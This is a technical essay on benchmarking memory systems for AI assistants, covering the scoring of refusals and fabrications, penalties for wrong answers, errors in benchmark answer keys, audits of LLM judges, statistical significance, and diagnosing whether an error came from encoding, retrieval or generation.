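It is unclear what mix of answerable and unanswerable questions would be realistic. People rarely ask an assistant to recall something they know they never told it, but they may misremember what they said. A tester can avoid choosing a mix by reporting the two groups separately, so that readers can weight the scores to fit their own use. System A answers 43% of the answerable questions correctly and declines 100% of the unanswerable ones, while System B answers 86% correctly and declines 33%.

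Comparing how often a system attempts answerable and unanswerable questions shows whether it can tell them apart. Comparing stored gold memories with stored distractors provides a similar test for extraction. System A attempts 43% of the answerable questions and none of the unanswerable ones, a difference of 43 percentage points. System B attempts 100% and 67%, a difference of 33 points. A system that always declines or always answers has a difference of zero.

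### What a wrong answer should cost

Plain accuracy gives zero points for a wrong answer and for an unjustified refusal, although a confident invention usually does more harm. A tester can instead subtract a penalty $\lambda$ for each wrong answer:

$$\text{score} = \frac{N_{\text{correct}} - \lambda N_{\text{wrong}}}{N_{\text{total}}}$$

With a penalty of one point, System A scores (6 − 0)/10, or 0.60, and System B scores (7 − 3)/10, or 0.40. System A therefore leads, although System B had the higher accuracy. They would tie if the penalty were a third of a point.

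Adam Kalai and colleagues set out the general argument for such penalties in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess can gain a point but never lose one, so a model always scores at least as well by guessing as by declining. Developers who train and select models for high scores on these tests end up with models that guess.

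They propose telling the model in the question how confident it needs to be before it answers, and setting the penalty to match. A model that is right with probability *p* gains $p - \lambda(1-p)$ points on average by answering and zero by declining. Answering is therefore worthwhile only if

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1 + \lambda}$$

A penalty of one point corresponds to a threshold of 50%, and a penalty of nine points to a threshold of 90%.

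This scheme gives zero points for every refusal, whereas HaluMem gives full credit for declining an unanswerable question. Under this scheme, the two systems in the example tie, because System A has three points from its right answers and System B has six minus three. Giving credit for justified refusals seems fairer in a memory test, because the tester knows which facts the user never mentioned, and recognizing such a gap is part of the task.

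On HaluMem-Long, a one-point penalty reduces Memobase's score from 33.6% to 4.1%, moving it from fourth place to last. Mem0 and Mem0-Graph fall to about 11%. All three would then score below a system that always declines, which would get 23.9%. MemOS stays first on both HaluMem-Long and HaluMem-Medium. On HaluMem-Medium, Zep drops from second place to fourth, only 0.3 percentage points behind Mem0.

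The most obvious objection to penalties is that no single value suits every use. A wrong guess about Nadia's favorite restaurant would do her little harm, while a wrong statement about her medication could be dangerous. A tester who picks one penalty makes a decision that belongs to the people who will use the assistant.

Refusals can also do harm. If a user has reported a peanut allergy and the assistant later says it has no record of any allergies, the omission could be as dangerous as a fabrication. A scoring rule that penalizes only wrong answers does not penalize this reply.

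The proposal also depends on the model being able to estimate how likely it is to be right. If the store contains "Nadia is a lead researcher", the answering model has little evidence that this might be wrong. Ha and colleagues traced nearly all of the unsupported answers they studied to faulty notes, and a more cautious answering model would probably not have prevented many of those answers. A penalty would still give developers a reason to improve the notes. But applying one to the HaluMem answers would be unfair, because the models that produced them had no warning of it.

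These are good reasons not to rely on a single penalty, but they don't justify scoring by accuracy alone, which sets the penalty at zero. A tester can publish the counts of correct, wrong and declined answers, as HaluMem does in percentages, and state the penalty at which the ranking changes. For Systems A and B, that penalty is a third of a point. System A is the better choice for a developer who would deduct more than that for a fabrication.

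### Why less retrieval can mean more refusals

Tavakoli and colleagues tested the parts of their own memory system, LIGHT, by removing them one at a time. LIGHT gives the model passages retrieved from the conversation, a running set of notes called a scratchpad, and the most recent messages. Without retrieval, its abstention score at 100,000 tokens rose from 0.475 to 0.725. The other scores show what it lost:

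| Length in tokens | Abstention, with retrieval | Abstention, without | Fact recall, with retrieval | Fact recall, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.475 | 0.725 | 0.479 | 0.329 |
| 500,000 | 0.571 | 0.571 | 0.506 | 0.254 |
| 1 million | 0.500 | 0.664 | 0.366 | 0.246 |
| 10 million | 0.550 | 0.800 | 0.350 | 0.000 |

At 100,000 tokens, retrieval made the system better at declining and worse at recalling facts, but the average over all ten abilities was 0.311 with or without it, so the average alone does not show these changes. The sample is small, with apparently about 40 abstention questions at this length, so the increase in abstention amounts to about ten answers.

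Retrieved passages on a related subject may make the model more likely to answer. A question about what Manuel advised at an investor meetup, for example, might bring up other passages about Manuel that don't contain the advice. But this can't be the whole explanation, because retrieving more passages did not lower the abstention score further. At 100,000 tokens, the score was 0.725 with no retrieved passages, 0.475 with five and 0.625 with twenty. Perhaps a model that sees more of the conversation can tell more easily that something is missing.

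Giving the model the full conversation did not reliably improve abstention either. At 100,000 tokens, Llama-4-Maverick scored 0.200 with the full conversation and 0.800 with five retrieved passages and no other notes. Gemini-2.0-flash scored 0.800 both ways. LIGHT scored lower on abstention than plain retrieval with all four models tested at this length, although its average over all abilities was higher.

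ReadAgent, another memory method in the comparison, comes close to the system that always declines. At 100,000 tokens it scored 0.850 on abstention but only 0.066 on recalling facts. At 10 million tokens it scored 0.750 and 0.000.

### LoCoMo's missing answers

LoCoMo's adversarial category contains the 446 questions that a system should decline. Tanguturi found that the field for the correct answer was empty for 444 of them. The other two have "no" as the answer.

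As of April 2026, the LoCoMo script in Mem0's public code marks any reply wrong when the correct answer field is empty, so an honest refusal and an invented answer both score zero. The empty field wouldn't be a problem if the script treated any refusal as correct. A system that always declined would get almost nothing under this script instead of 22.5%. Tanguturi published a five-line correction.

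His conclusion that published adversarial scores for LoCoMo do not measure refusals goes too far, because the fault is in one script and some researchers use their own judges. *EvalMem*, for example, includes all 446 questions and counts a refusal as the right response. An adversarial score is therefore usable if the paper explains how it treats the empty answers.

Most papers on memory systems leave out LoCoMo's adversarial questions and report results only on the other 1,540. *Synthius-Mem* (Gadzhiev and Kislov, 2026) lists the published LoCoMo results of 11 other systems, and ten of these results exclude the adversarial category. Tanguturi quotes a co-founder of Mem0 who wrote, during a dispute with Zep over LoCoMo scores, that the benchmark requires this exclusion. Separately, some of the gold answers to the answerable questions are wrong.

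If a LoCoMo score leaves out the adversarial questions, declining is never right on the remaining 1,540, so a system loses nothing by guessing. Without the three unanswerable questions in the example, System B's accuracy would rise from 70% to 86% and System A's would fall from 60% to 43%. The score would then measure how much a system can recall, but not how often it invents an answer when it has nothing to recall.

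### Synthius-Mem's 99.6% on adversarial questions

Gadzhiev and Kislov, who work for the company that develops Synthius-Mem, report that the system achieved one of the highest refusal scores on LoCoMo. It gave a wrong response to only two of 442 adversarial questions, a score of 99.55%. They also tested four simpler methods on the same questions. The column for answerable questions in the table below is calculated from their other figures.

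| Method | Adversarial questions | Answerable questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthius-Mem | 99.55% | 92.7% | 94.37% |
| Running summary of the conversation | 97.7% | 5.3% | 27.86% |
| Last 20 turns only | 96.5% | 10.2% | 31.26% |
| Search that returns three sessions | 95.9% | 45.4% | 57.74% |
| Whole conversation | 87.8% | 84.7% | 85.46% |

The method with the second-highest adversarial score got eight more adversarial questions wrong than Synthius-Mem and could answer only about one in twenty answerable questions. Gadzhiev and Kislov acknowledge that such methods score well by declining almost everything. Synthius-Mem's 99.55% adversarial score is impressive only because it also scored 92.7% on answerable questions, which a system that declined almost everything could not do.

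The result is less certain because the test left out some questions. Gadzhiev and Kislov describe their 1,813 questions as the full LoCoMo dataset, but the usual set has 1,986. They omitted four adversarial questions and 169 answerable ones without explaining why. If Synthius-Mem had failed all 173, its overall score would be about 86% instead of 94.37%, but its adversarial score would still be about 98.7%. The omissions therefore matter more for the accuracy claim than for the refusal claim.

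GPT-4.1-mini generated and graded Synthius-Mem's answers, while Gemini 3 Flash generated the answers for the simpler methods. Some differences in the table could therefore come from the models instead of the memory. The judge also counted hedged replies to adversarial questions as correct, so "I'm not certain, but I think she went to Lisbon" might pass, although it would mislead the user.

Gadzhiev and Kislov attribute the result to how Synthius-Mem stores facts. It sorts them into six areas, such as biography, work and social circle, and looks for an answer in the relevant area. If the search returns nothing, the model can take that as a sign to decline. A search by similarity always returns the closest notes, even if they are irrelevant.

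This is plausible, but an empty result doesn't prove that the user never mentioned something. Synthius-Mem deliberately leaves out minor details, such as the name of a restaurant that came up once, and it answered only 57.66% of questions about such details correctly. If the user later asks about that restaurant, the empty result may lead the assistant to wrongly decline to answer. The design reduces fabrications but causes some omissions.

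Synthius-Mem also builds a separate store for each of the two speakers in a LoCoMo conversation. This should help with any question that attributes one speaker's experience to the other, because that experience won't be in the store the system searches. An assistant with a single user would benefit less, so the score may not carry over to ordinary use. HaluMem's boundary and conflict questions, which concern one user, would be a useful second test.

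### True memories that should not be used

An assistant can also give a bad answer by misusing a true memory. Suppose Nadia has a shellfish allergy and asks for help planning a colleague's birthday dinner, which she won't attend. If the assistant leaves out shellfish, it has applied a correct note to the wrong person. The reply fabricates nothing, so HaluMem's judging criteria give no basis for marking it down. The judge also ignores irrelevant additions that don't affect the conclusion, so an assistant could mention Nadia's health in an unrelated answer and still get full credit.

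*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on this problem. In each of the 500 test cases, the model receives 4 to 16 notes about a user, followed by a question. In 200 cases, some of the notes come from an unrelated part of the user's life and should not influence the answer. In another 200, the notes record a belief or trait of the user, and the question calls for an objective answer that doesn't simply agree with the user. The remaining 100 require the model to use the notes, so a model can't do well overall by ignoring them.

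The median failure rate was 53% for unrelated notes, about 97% for the user's beliefs and traits, and 16.5% for useful notes. Four of the models illustrate how much the results varied:

| Model | Misuses unrelated notes | Defers to the user's beliefs or traits | Fails to use helpful notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4.0% | 59.0% | 23.0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.0% | 88.0% | 53.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.0% | 87.5% | 2.0% |
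| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100.0% | 4.0% |

GPT-4o rarely misused unrelated notes, but it also failed to make full use of helpful ones in more than half of cases, so it may have avoided misuse partly because it tends to ignore notes in general. Claude Opus 4.5 misused unrelated notes only slightly more often than GPT-4o and almost always used the helpful ones.

These rates overstate how often the problem would occur in normal use. Pulipaka and colleagues used a search program to find combinations of notes and questions that made models fail, and kept the most effective ones. They also ran each of the first two types of case three times and counted a failure if any reply was bad. A median of 53% under this rule corresponds to a single-reply failure rate of between 22% and 53%, depending on how much the cases differ in difficulty. The comparison between models is more informative than the rates,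 although newer models may behave differently.

The notes seem to cause much of the problem. When the researchers swapped notes at random between test cases, misuse of unrelated notes became 2 to 12 times less common. Removing the notes also made the assistants much less likely to defer to the user's beliefs.

Withholding notes that are not similar enough to the question reduces misuse, but it also keeps useful notes from the model. Raising the required similarity from 0% to 60% lowered the average failure rate for unrelated notes from 50% to 0%, and for beliefs and traits from 88% to 14%. A tester who measured only misuse would see this large improvement but miss that the failure rate for useful notes rose from 20% to 97%, because the model hardly ever received them.

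Having a separate language model choose the relevant notes was a better compromise. It lowered the failure rate for unrelated notes from 50% to 31% and raised the failure rate for useful notes only from 19% to 27%. But it had almost no effect on deference to the user's beliefs. A note about a belief is often closely related to the question, so a filter that checks only for relevance tends to let it through. The answering model then has to treat the note as information about the user rather than as evidence that the belief is true.

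## Checking the grader and the answer key

An LLM judge can misread an answer, and the reference answer it uses can be wrong. Either error changes a system's score, and errors that affect two systems differently can reverse their ranking.

### How a judge's errors change a score

Let *a* be the share of questions that a system truly answers correctly. If the judge accepts a share *s* of the right answers and a share *f* of the wrong ones, the measured score is

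$$m = s\,a + f\,(1-a)$$

Suppose Systems A and B truly answer 60% and 70% of a large set of questions correctly, and the judge has an *s* of 0.95 and an *f* of 0.10. System A scores 0.95 × 0.60 + 0.10 × 0.40, or 61.0%. System B scores 69.5%. Both scores are close to the truth because the wrong answers that the judge accepts roughly offset the right ones it rejects. But the gap between the systems shrinks from 10 percentage points to 8.5:

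$$m_B - m_A = (s-f)(a_B-a_A)$$

A judge that accepted right and wrong answers equally often would show no gap at all. A tester who has measured *s* and *f* can recover the true score:

$$a = \frac{m-f}{s-f}$$

These formulas allow a fair comparison only if the judge has the same error rates on both systems' answers. Suppose System B's wrong answers are specific and System A's are vague. Asked for Nadia's job title, System B wrongly answers "lead researcher", while System A answers "she works in research", which is true but doesn't give the title. If the judge accepts 10% of specific wrong answers and 60% of vague ones, System B still scores 69.5%, but System A scores 81.0%. System A leads by 11.5 points, although its true accuracy is 10 points lower.

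Refusals have the opposite effect, because a judge will rarely accept "I don't know" as the answer to an answerable question. This makes *f* close to zero for a system that declines whenever it lacks the right note. If System A behaved this way, it would score 57.0% and trail by 12.5 points. A lenient judge therefore increases the advantage that guessing already has over refusing under plain accuracy.

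Very low error rates are especially unreliable. Mem0's update hallucination rate of 0.45% on HaluMem-Medium means that the judge labelled about 14 updates as hallucinations. A judge that wrongly applied this label to one update in 220 would have produced the same rate even if Mem0 had made no such errors. A tester could check the labels by reading all 14 updates.

### What audits of judges have found

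Researchers can estimate *s* and *f* by having people grade the same answers as the judge. Shu, Jonnalagedda and colleagues (2026) did this for 100 LoCoMo answers in *REMem*, a paper on a memory system that stores dated events. Their judge used Mem0's grading prompts and agreed with the human grade in 93 cases. It accepted five wrong answers, which had incomplete lists or errors about time, and rejected two right ones because it didn't recognize a paraphrase.

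The human grader accepted 71 of the 100 answers. The judge accepted 69 of those 71, so *s* is 97%, and 5 of the other 29, so *f* is 17%. With these error rates, the judge would shrink a true gap between two systems by about a fifth. Its 93% agreement with the human grader makes it look more accurate than this because most of the answers were right, and it graded right answers well. Its grades still matched the human grades much better than word-level F1, which counts shared words, with a correlation of 0.83 compared with 0.55.

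The audit in *EvalMem* used 120 answers drawn at random from LoCoMo, LongMemEval and DynaMem-Bench. The annotators did not know which system or benchmark an answer came from, or what the judge, GPT-5-mini, had decided. The judge matched their final label in 96.7% of cases, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.91. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the judge and the humans labeled independently, each accepting their usual share of answers. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The same calculation gives about 0.82 for the judge that Shu and colleagues used.

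The four disagreements in *EvalMem* came from hedged guesses at unanswerable questions, dates in an unexpected form, and long answers that mixed the right value with outdated details. Regrading the LoCoMo answers with GPT-4o changed no system's accuracy by more than 0.6 percentage points and left the ranking the same. This suggests the choice between these two judges matters little, though both could make the same mistakes.

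Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) carried out a much larger audit in *LazyMem*, which presents a memory system that stores raw messages and condenses the relevant ones only when a question arrives. Three annotators checked every label that the judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, gave to answers from LazyMem and the methods compared with it. They found 294 errors in 3,768 labels on LoCoMo, and 293 of these were right answers marked wrong. In 1,300 labels on LongMemEval, they found 18 right answers marked wrong and 16 wrong answers marked right.

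The values of *s* and *f* in the table are calculated from the published counts and scores.

| Audit | Benchmark | Labels checked | Agreement | Right answers accepted (*s*) | Wrong answers accepted (*f*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shu and colleagues | LoCoMo | 100 | 93.0% | 97% | 17% |
| Yu and colleagues | LoCoMo | 3,768 | 92.2% | 88% | 0.1% |
| Yu and colleagues | LongMemEval | 1,300 | 97.4% | 98% | 5% |
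| *EvalMem* | Three benchmarks | 120 | 96.7% | Not reported | Not reported |

The two LoCoMo audits found nearly the same rate of agreement, but one judge's errors were mostly too lenient and the other's were almost always too strict. The agreement rate alone is therefore not enough to correct a score.

The strict judge accepted about 94% of the right answers from NanoMemory, another system that condenses messages at question time, but only about 80% of those from Mem0. Before correction, NanoMemory scored 68% and a plain search for the 20 most relevant messages scored 67%, but after correction the search led by 74% to 72%.

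Many of the rejections were about wording. For example, the judge treated "3" and "3 weddings" as different answers, and it sometimes ignored a right answer because the system had added that no exact date was available. The annotators could see the judge's decision while they worked, unlike those in *EvalMem*. This may have made them more likely to agree with it, so the true number of errors could be higher.

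### A strict judge and a lenient one

Penfield Labs' *We audited LoCoMo* (2026) reports a far more lenient judge. Penfield Labs generated deliberately wrong answers to all 1,540 answerable LoCoMo questions and had GPT-4o-mini grade them, using prompts from published evaluations. The judge accepted 62.81% of vague answers that identified the right topic but missed every specific detail. It accepted about 11% of answers with a specific error, such as a wrong name or date.

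By contrast, the judge in the LazyMem audit accepted one wrong LoCoMo answer out of roughly 1,280. The two audits used different judge models and prompts. A judge instructed to accept any answer on the right topic will let vague answers through, while one instructed to require a close match may reject "3" when the expected answer is "3 weddings".

The two audits also graded different kinds of answers. Penfield Labs designed its answers to be wrong, so its test could not show whether the judge was too strict. Yu and colleagues graded answers from real systems, few of which may have been as vague as Penfield's. Neither group tried its judge on the other's answers, so it is unclear how much of the contrast comes from the judge and how much from the answers. Shu and colleagues' results imply that 17% of real systems' wrong answers on LoCoMo pass, which suggests that ordinary wrong answers pass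 much less often than deliberately vague ones. But that estimate rests on only 29 wrong answers, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 35%.

The 63% is therefore not an error rate for published LoCoMo scores. Score differences below this threshold can still be interpretable, although Penfield Labs argues otherwise. Even if the judge accepted 63% of all wrong answers and 95% of right ones, a true gap of 10 points would still appear as a gap of about three. Comparisons are more likely to mislead when one system gives vaguer answers than another, as in the example with Systems A and B.

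Penfield acknowledges working on its own memory project, so it has an interest in casting doubt on a benchmark that its competitors use. But it has published its method, its scripts and a list of every error it found in the answer key, so others can check each claim.

### Errors in the answer keys

That list has 99 entries, so by Penfield Labs' count 6.4% of the answers to LoCoMo's 1,540 answerable questions are wrong. One reference answer is "Ferrari 488 GTB", but the conversation mentions only "this beauty", next to a picture captioned "a red sports car". The car's model appears only in a search term for the stock photo, and no memory system receives that term. In another case, a speaker says "last Saturday" on a Thursday and the key gives the date of the Sunday. In 24 questions, the key attributes a statement to the wrong speaker.

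The LazyMem audit provides some independent support for this error rate. Its annotators checked 314 questions from two of LoCoMo's ten conversations and found 19 wrong reference answers (6.1%). For comparison, about 4.3% of the HaluMem items that annotators checked lacked support in the dialogue.

A system that answered every question correctly would contradict the 99 wrong entries in the answer key, so it would score about 93.6% with a perfect judge. With the judge from the first example, it would score 0.936 × 0.95 + 0.064 × 0.10, or about 90%. A system that scores above 93.6% on these questions has probably benefited from a lenient judge or repeated some of the key's mistakes.

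Wrong reference answers distort comparisons less than they distort scores, because they usually lower both systems' scores by the same amount. The 24 speaker errors are an exception, because a system that keeps track of who said what loses points on them. This could put it at a disadvantage of up to 1.6 percentage points against a system that confuses the speakers in the same way as the answer key.

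Errors in the answer key also make it harder to tell whether the key or the judge is at fault, because a judge that faithfully follows a wrong reference answer will reject a right one. The 19 faulty questions account for 228 of the 3,768 LoCoMo labels in the LazyMem audit, but Yu and colleagues do not report how many of the 293 wrongly rejected answers were to those questions. Their judge may therefore have been less strict than the figures suggest.

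The audit reported no wrong reference answers among the 100 LongMemEval questions it covered. The error rate across the whole benchmark could still be as high as about 4%, or some 18 of its 500 questions.

Errors can spread when researchers reuse a dataset. According to Penfield Labs, the later benchmark LoCoMo-Plus contains all 1,540 original questions unchanged, including those with wrong answers. Checking every entry by hand is slow, so *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* proposes using statistics on how different models answer each question to flag suspicious items for experts to review. A question that the best models consistently miss and the weakest get right would be an obvious candidate.

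The grading code needs checking as well. AutoMem, which develops a memory system, found that its LoCoMo script had searched for dates in the questions instead of the answers. Fixing this raised its score on questions about time from 22.2% to 92.06%, with no change to the memory system. A second bug had given the system 100% in the adversarial category, where the reference answers are missing.

### How many questions a claim needs

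Even with a perfect judge and key, a score depends on which questions the benchmark happens to include. A system that handles 27 of LongMemEval's 30 unanswerable questions correctly scores 90%, but its true rate on questions of this kind could be quite different. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty. For an observed share $\hat{p}$ on *n* questions, the 95% interval is

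$$\frac{\hat{p}+\frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

Over many samples, intervals calculated this way contain the true rate about 95% of the time. For a score of 27 out of 30, the interval is about 74% to 97%. Another system that scores 24 out of 30 has an interval of about 63% to 90%, so this is weak evidence that the first system is better at declining to answer.

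The same problem affects subsets of larger benchmarks. LoCoMo's smallest category of answerable questions has only 96 questions, so a system that gets half of them right has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way. Penfield's *Proposal* for a new benchmark reports that 56% of comparisons between systems within a single LoCoMo category are indistinguishable from noise. It calls for 400 questions per category, which would reduce the margin to about five points.

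These margins assume that the questions are independent, but LoCoMo's come from only ten conversations. A system that misses one important fact may fail several questions about it. If *k* is the number of questions per conversation and $\rho$ the correlation between results within a conversation, the effective number of questions is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

With 154 questions per conversation and a correlation of just 0.02 between results within a conversation, LoCoMo's 1,540 questions provide about as much information as 380 independent ones. HaluMem has the same weakness, since its 3,467 questions concern 20 users. A tester can estimate the uncertainty in a score by repeatedly drawing whole conversations or users at random, with replacement, and measuring how much the recalculated scores vary.

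### Comparing systems on the same questions

Two systems usually answer the same questions, and a comparison can take advantage of this. Questions that both get right or both get wrong carry no information about which is better. McNemar's test uses only the others. If *b* is the number of questions that only the first system answers correctly and *c* the number that only the second does, the test statistic is

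$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

The statistic would exceed 3.84 less than 5% of the time if the systems were equally good. Suppose System A gets 60 out of 100 questions right and System B gets 70. If only A is right on 5 questions and only B on 15, the statistic is 5.0, which is fairly good evidence that B is better. If those numbers are 25 and 35, the statistic is 1.7, which isn't good evidence. The overall scores are the same in both cases, so readers can't run this test unless the researchers publish the result for each question.

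The method can detect small improvements. *EvalMem* added a search index to several memory systems and tested each on LoCoMo's 1,986 questions before and after. EverMemOS rose from 72.4% to 73.4%. The index corrected 40 of its answers and made 20 correct ones wrong, which gives a statistic of 6.67 and a 95% interval for the change of about 0.2 to 1.8 percentage points. If the two runs had used different questions, the interval would be about −1.8 to 3.8 points, and the gain would look like chance.

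This result still needs some caution because the researchers ran the test on seven systems, and each additional test makes it more likely that one will pass by luck. A common correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.7% here. EverMemOS, at 1.0%, narrowly misses this threshold, while five of the other systems pass it easily.

Some published gains are too small for any paired test to confirm. In the LazyMem comparison, the small trained version of LazyMem answered 85 of 100 LongMemEval questions correctly, and the best competing method answered 82. The most favorable case for LazyMem is that it got every question right that its competitor did, plus three more. Even then, a difference at least that large would arise by chance 25% of the time if the two were equally good. After the annotators corrected the judge's errors, the lead was two questions.

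A paired test accounts for chance but not for a biased judge. If the judge favors vague answers, adding more questions only makes the wrong ranking look more certain.

### Validating a judge before using it

A tester can check for such bias before grading the full set of answers:

1. Fix the judge's model version, prompt and settings. Run the grading script on a few cases with an obvious result, such as the reference answer itself, an empty reply and a refusal.

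2. Draw real answers at random from every system in the comparison. Continue until the sample includes about 100 wrong answers per system, because a sample of mostly right answers says little about *f*. If the judge accepts 10 of 100 wrong answers, the interval for *f* is still about 6% to 17%.

3. Have two people grade each answer independently, with access to the conversation but not to the system's name or the judge's verdict. A third person settles disagreements. *EvalMem*'s annotators first practiced on 30 examples that did not count toward the results. The graders should record wrong reference answers separately, so that the judge doesn't get the blame for them.

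4. Calculate *s* and *f* for each system and each type of question. HaluMem's judge chooses among several labels, so the tester needs a table that shows how often it turns each true label into each of the others. Extraction, updates and answers have different grading instructions and need separate checks.

5. Add answers written to expose particular weaknesses. For Nadia's current job title, these could include "she works in research", "lead researcher", the outdated "research associate", and a reply that lists two titles without choosing. Correct paraphrases belong in the set too, to catch a judge that is too strict. Penfield's *Proposal* would require a judge to reject more than 95% of deliberately wrong answers. One that accepted 4 out of 200 would roughly meet this standard even at the upper end of its interval. The results on these answers should stay separate from *s* and *f*, because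 real systems produce a different mix of errors.

6. If *s* and *f* are similar for all systems, correct the scores with the formula for *a*. The uncertainty grows too, since the correction divides the margin of error by *s* − *f*, and the estimates of *s* and *f* have margins of their own. If the judge clearly treats the systems differently, revise its prompt and repeat the check on new answers. A prompt adjusted to fit one sample will usually look better on that sample than on others.

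7. Publish every question, answer and verdict with the scores, and repeat the check whenever the judge model changes or a new system writes in a noticeably different style.

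## Finding which step caused a wrong answer

A reliable grade shows that an answer is wrong but not why. Systems A and B both called Nadia a "research associate", but System A had never recorded her promotion, while System B had kept the old title next to the new one. To tell such cases apart, a tester has to inspect the memory store and the notes given to the model as well as the answer.

### Three checks for each question

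*EvalMem* uses three checks, each carried out by an LLM judge, to find which step caused a wrong answer. The system first answers the question as usual. The tester then collects an export of the system's memory store, the notes it passed to the answering model, and the answer. The benchmark supplies the passages that support the correct answer and a list of their key facts.

- The encoding check looks for the key facts anywhere in the store, whether or not the system's own search returned them. "Encoding" covers everything that writes to memory, so it includes both extraction and updating.
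- The retrieval check looks for the key facts among the notes that the system's search returned, normally ten.
- The generation check gives the answering model only the supporting passages and asks the question again. If the model now answers correctly, the fault probably lies in an earlier step.

For an unanswerable question, a system that works correctly has no false note on the subject, retrieves nothing misleading, and declines to answer when it has no evidence. The whole procedure takes about 47,000 input tokens per question, or about 94 million for LoCoMo's 1,986 questions.

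The results translate into 11 defect codes:

| Group | Answerable questions | Unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding | The fact is missing, ambiguous or stored with a wrong value | The store contains a false note that suggests an answer |
| Retrieval | The search misses a stored fact, ranks it below fifth place, or returns it in text that is less than 20% relevant | The search returns a misleading note, although the store has no false one |
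| Generation | The model ignores the perfect evidence or reasons wrongly from it | The model invents an answer when it has no evidence |

A search can't return a fact that isn't in the store, so a missing fact does not also count as a retrieval failure. A fact stored ambiguously or with a wrong value doesn't count as one either. Otherwise, every extraction failure would also make retrieval look worse.

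One error can still have several codes. Suppose System B's search returns only the old title, and the model answers "research associate" even when it is given the June conversation. The answer then has both a retrieval defect and a generation defect, and a developer who fixed only the search might see no improvement.

System A's original error counts as a wrong stored value, because its store holds only the outdated title. System B's counts as a retrieval failure, because its store holds the new title but the retrieved notes don't include it. This label is accurate but could mislead the developer. A better search might help, but the underlying fault is that System B never marked the old title as outdated, and none of the 11 codes is specific to updating.

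Other researchers give each error a single label. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026), the procedure goes through an ordered list of questions and stops at the first that applies. It starts by asking whether the correct fact reached the model and, if not, records a retrieval failure. *LongMemEval-V2* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn from past tasks, separates retrieval errors from reading errors, in which the model received the evidence but answered wrongly. Yuan and colleagues call the latter a utilization failure, or a hallucination if the answer directly contradicts the retrieved notes. The same mistake about Nadia's title can therefore have very different labels:

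| What happened | *EvalMem* | Yuan and colleagues | *LongMemEval-V2* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The store holds only the old title (System A) | Encoding | Retrieval | Retrieval |
| The store holds both titles, but the search returns only the old one (System B) | Retrieval | Retrieval | Retrieval |
| The search returns the new title in eighth place, and the model gives the old one | Retrieval | Utilization or hallucination | Reading |
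| The search returns the new title in first place with little irrelevant text, and the model gives the old one, but it succeeds with perfect evidence | No code | Utilization or hallucination | Reading |

The 11 codes don't cover the case in the last row. The generation check uses only perfect evidence, so it can't detect a model that handles clean passages well but overlooks the right note among the system's actual results.

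### When the evaluator misses a stored fact

The encoding check runs its own search, and if that search misses a stored fact, a retrieval failure looks like an encoding failure. To measure this risk, *EvalMem* built a store from the complete LoCoMo dialogues, which was certain to contain the facts behind all 1,540 answerable questions. A plain similarity search using only the question missed the facts for 459 of them (29.8%).

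The improved search missed 67 (4.4%). It adds the text of the evidence to the query, searches by keyword as well as by meaning, runs separate searches for people, dates and topics, and re-ranks the results over up to four rounds. Adding the evidence text helps most, and without it the miss rate rises to 18.4%. Using the evidence is legitimate here because the search results are never passed to the answering model.

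The evaluator's choice of search can noticeably change a diagnosis. Averaged over the seven systems tested, 12.0% of LoCoMo questions were answered wrongly with the fact stored but not retrieved, and 3.8% were answered wrongly with the fact missing. If the evaluator had used the plain search and that search's misses had been spread evenly, these figures would have been about 8.8% and 7.0%.

Misses by even the improved search could account for much of the 3.8%. Facts that are hard for the evaluator to find are probably hard for the system's own search too, so the misses may be concentrated among the wrong answers. If all 67 misses were among the wrong answers, they would make up 3.4% of LoCoMo's questions. Real stores contain summaries and short notes instead of full dialogue, and the miss rate for those could be higher or lower. But these misses make encoding look worse than it is, so they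 can't explain a finding that retrieval is the larger problem.

Human annotators agreed with the encoding judge in 94.7% of 150 cases, the retrieval judge in 95.3% and the generation judge in 93.3%. For encoding, however, the annotators saw only the notes that the evaluator's search had found, so their agreement shows that the judge read those notes correctly but doesn't show whether the search missed any.

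A wrong reference answer can also produce a false diagnosis, as seems to have happened in *EvalMem*'s worked example. The question is what Melanie's hand-painted bowl is a reminder of, and the reference answer is "art and self-expression". The memory system MemBox replied that the meaning was not specified. The three checks showed that the fact was in its store but not in its retrieved notes, and that the model answered correctly from perfect evidence, so *EvalMem* diagnosed a retrieval failure. But the supporting remark comes from Caroline, who mentions "my hand-painted bowl". If the bowl is Caroline's, MemBox made no error in declining to give a meaning for Melanie's.

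The procedure in *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* checks whether the reference answer is well defined only after checking whether the fact reached the model. It would therefore label the bowl case a retrieval failure as well. Testers should check the reference answer first.

### Results for seven systems

The table shows averages for seven memory systems, all with GPT-4o-mini as the answering model. The percentages are of all questions, but only wrong answers receive codes. The three groups overlap, so their percentages add up to more than the percentage of wrong answers.

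| Dataset | Wrong answers | Encoding defects | Retrieval defects | Generation defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | 31.9% | 7.7% | 22.1% | 6.5% |
| LongMemEval-S | 26.6% | 8.5% | 18.3% | 5.4% |
| DynaMem-Bench | 39.2% | 9.7% | 25.9% | 5.0% |

Retrieval defects were the most common type for every system on every dataset. On LoCoMo, about 69% of wrong answers had one. Retrieval can make a large difference to accuracy. On LoCoMo, MemBox had fewer encoding defects than TiMem, the most accurate system (5.9% against 7.1%), but it had more retrieval defects (25.7% against 17.0%) and was 12 percentage points less accurate.

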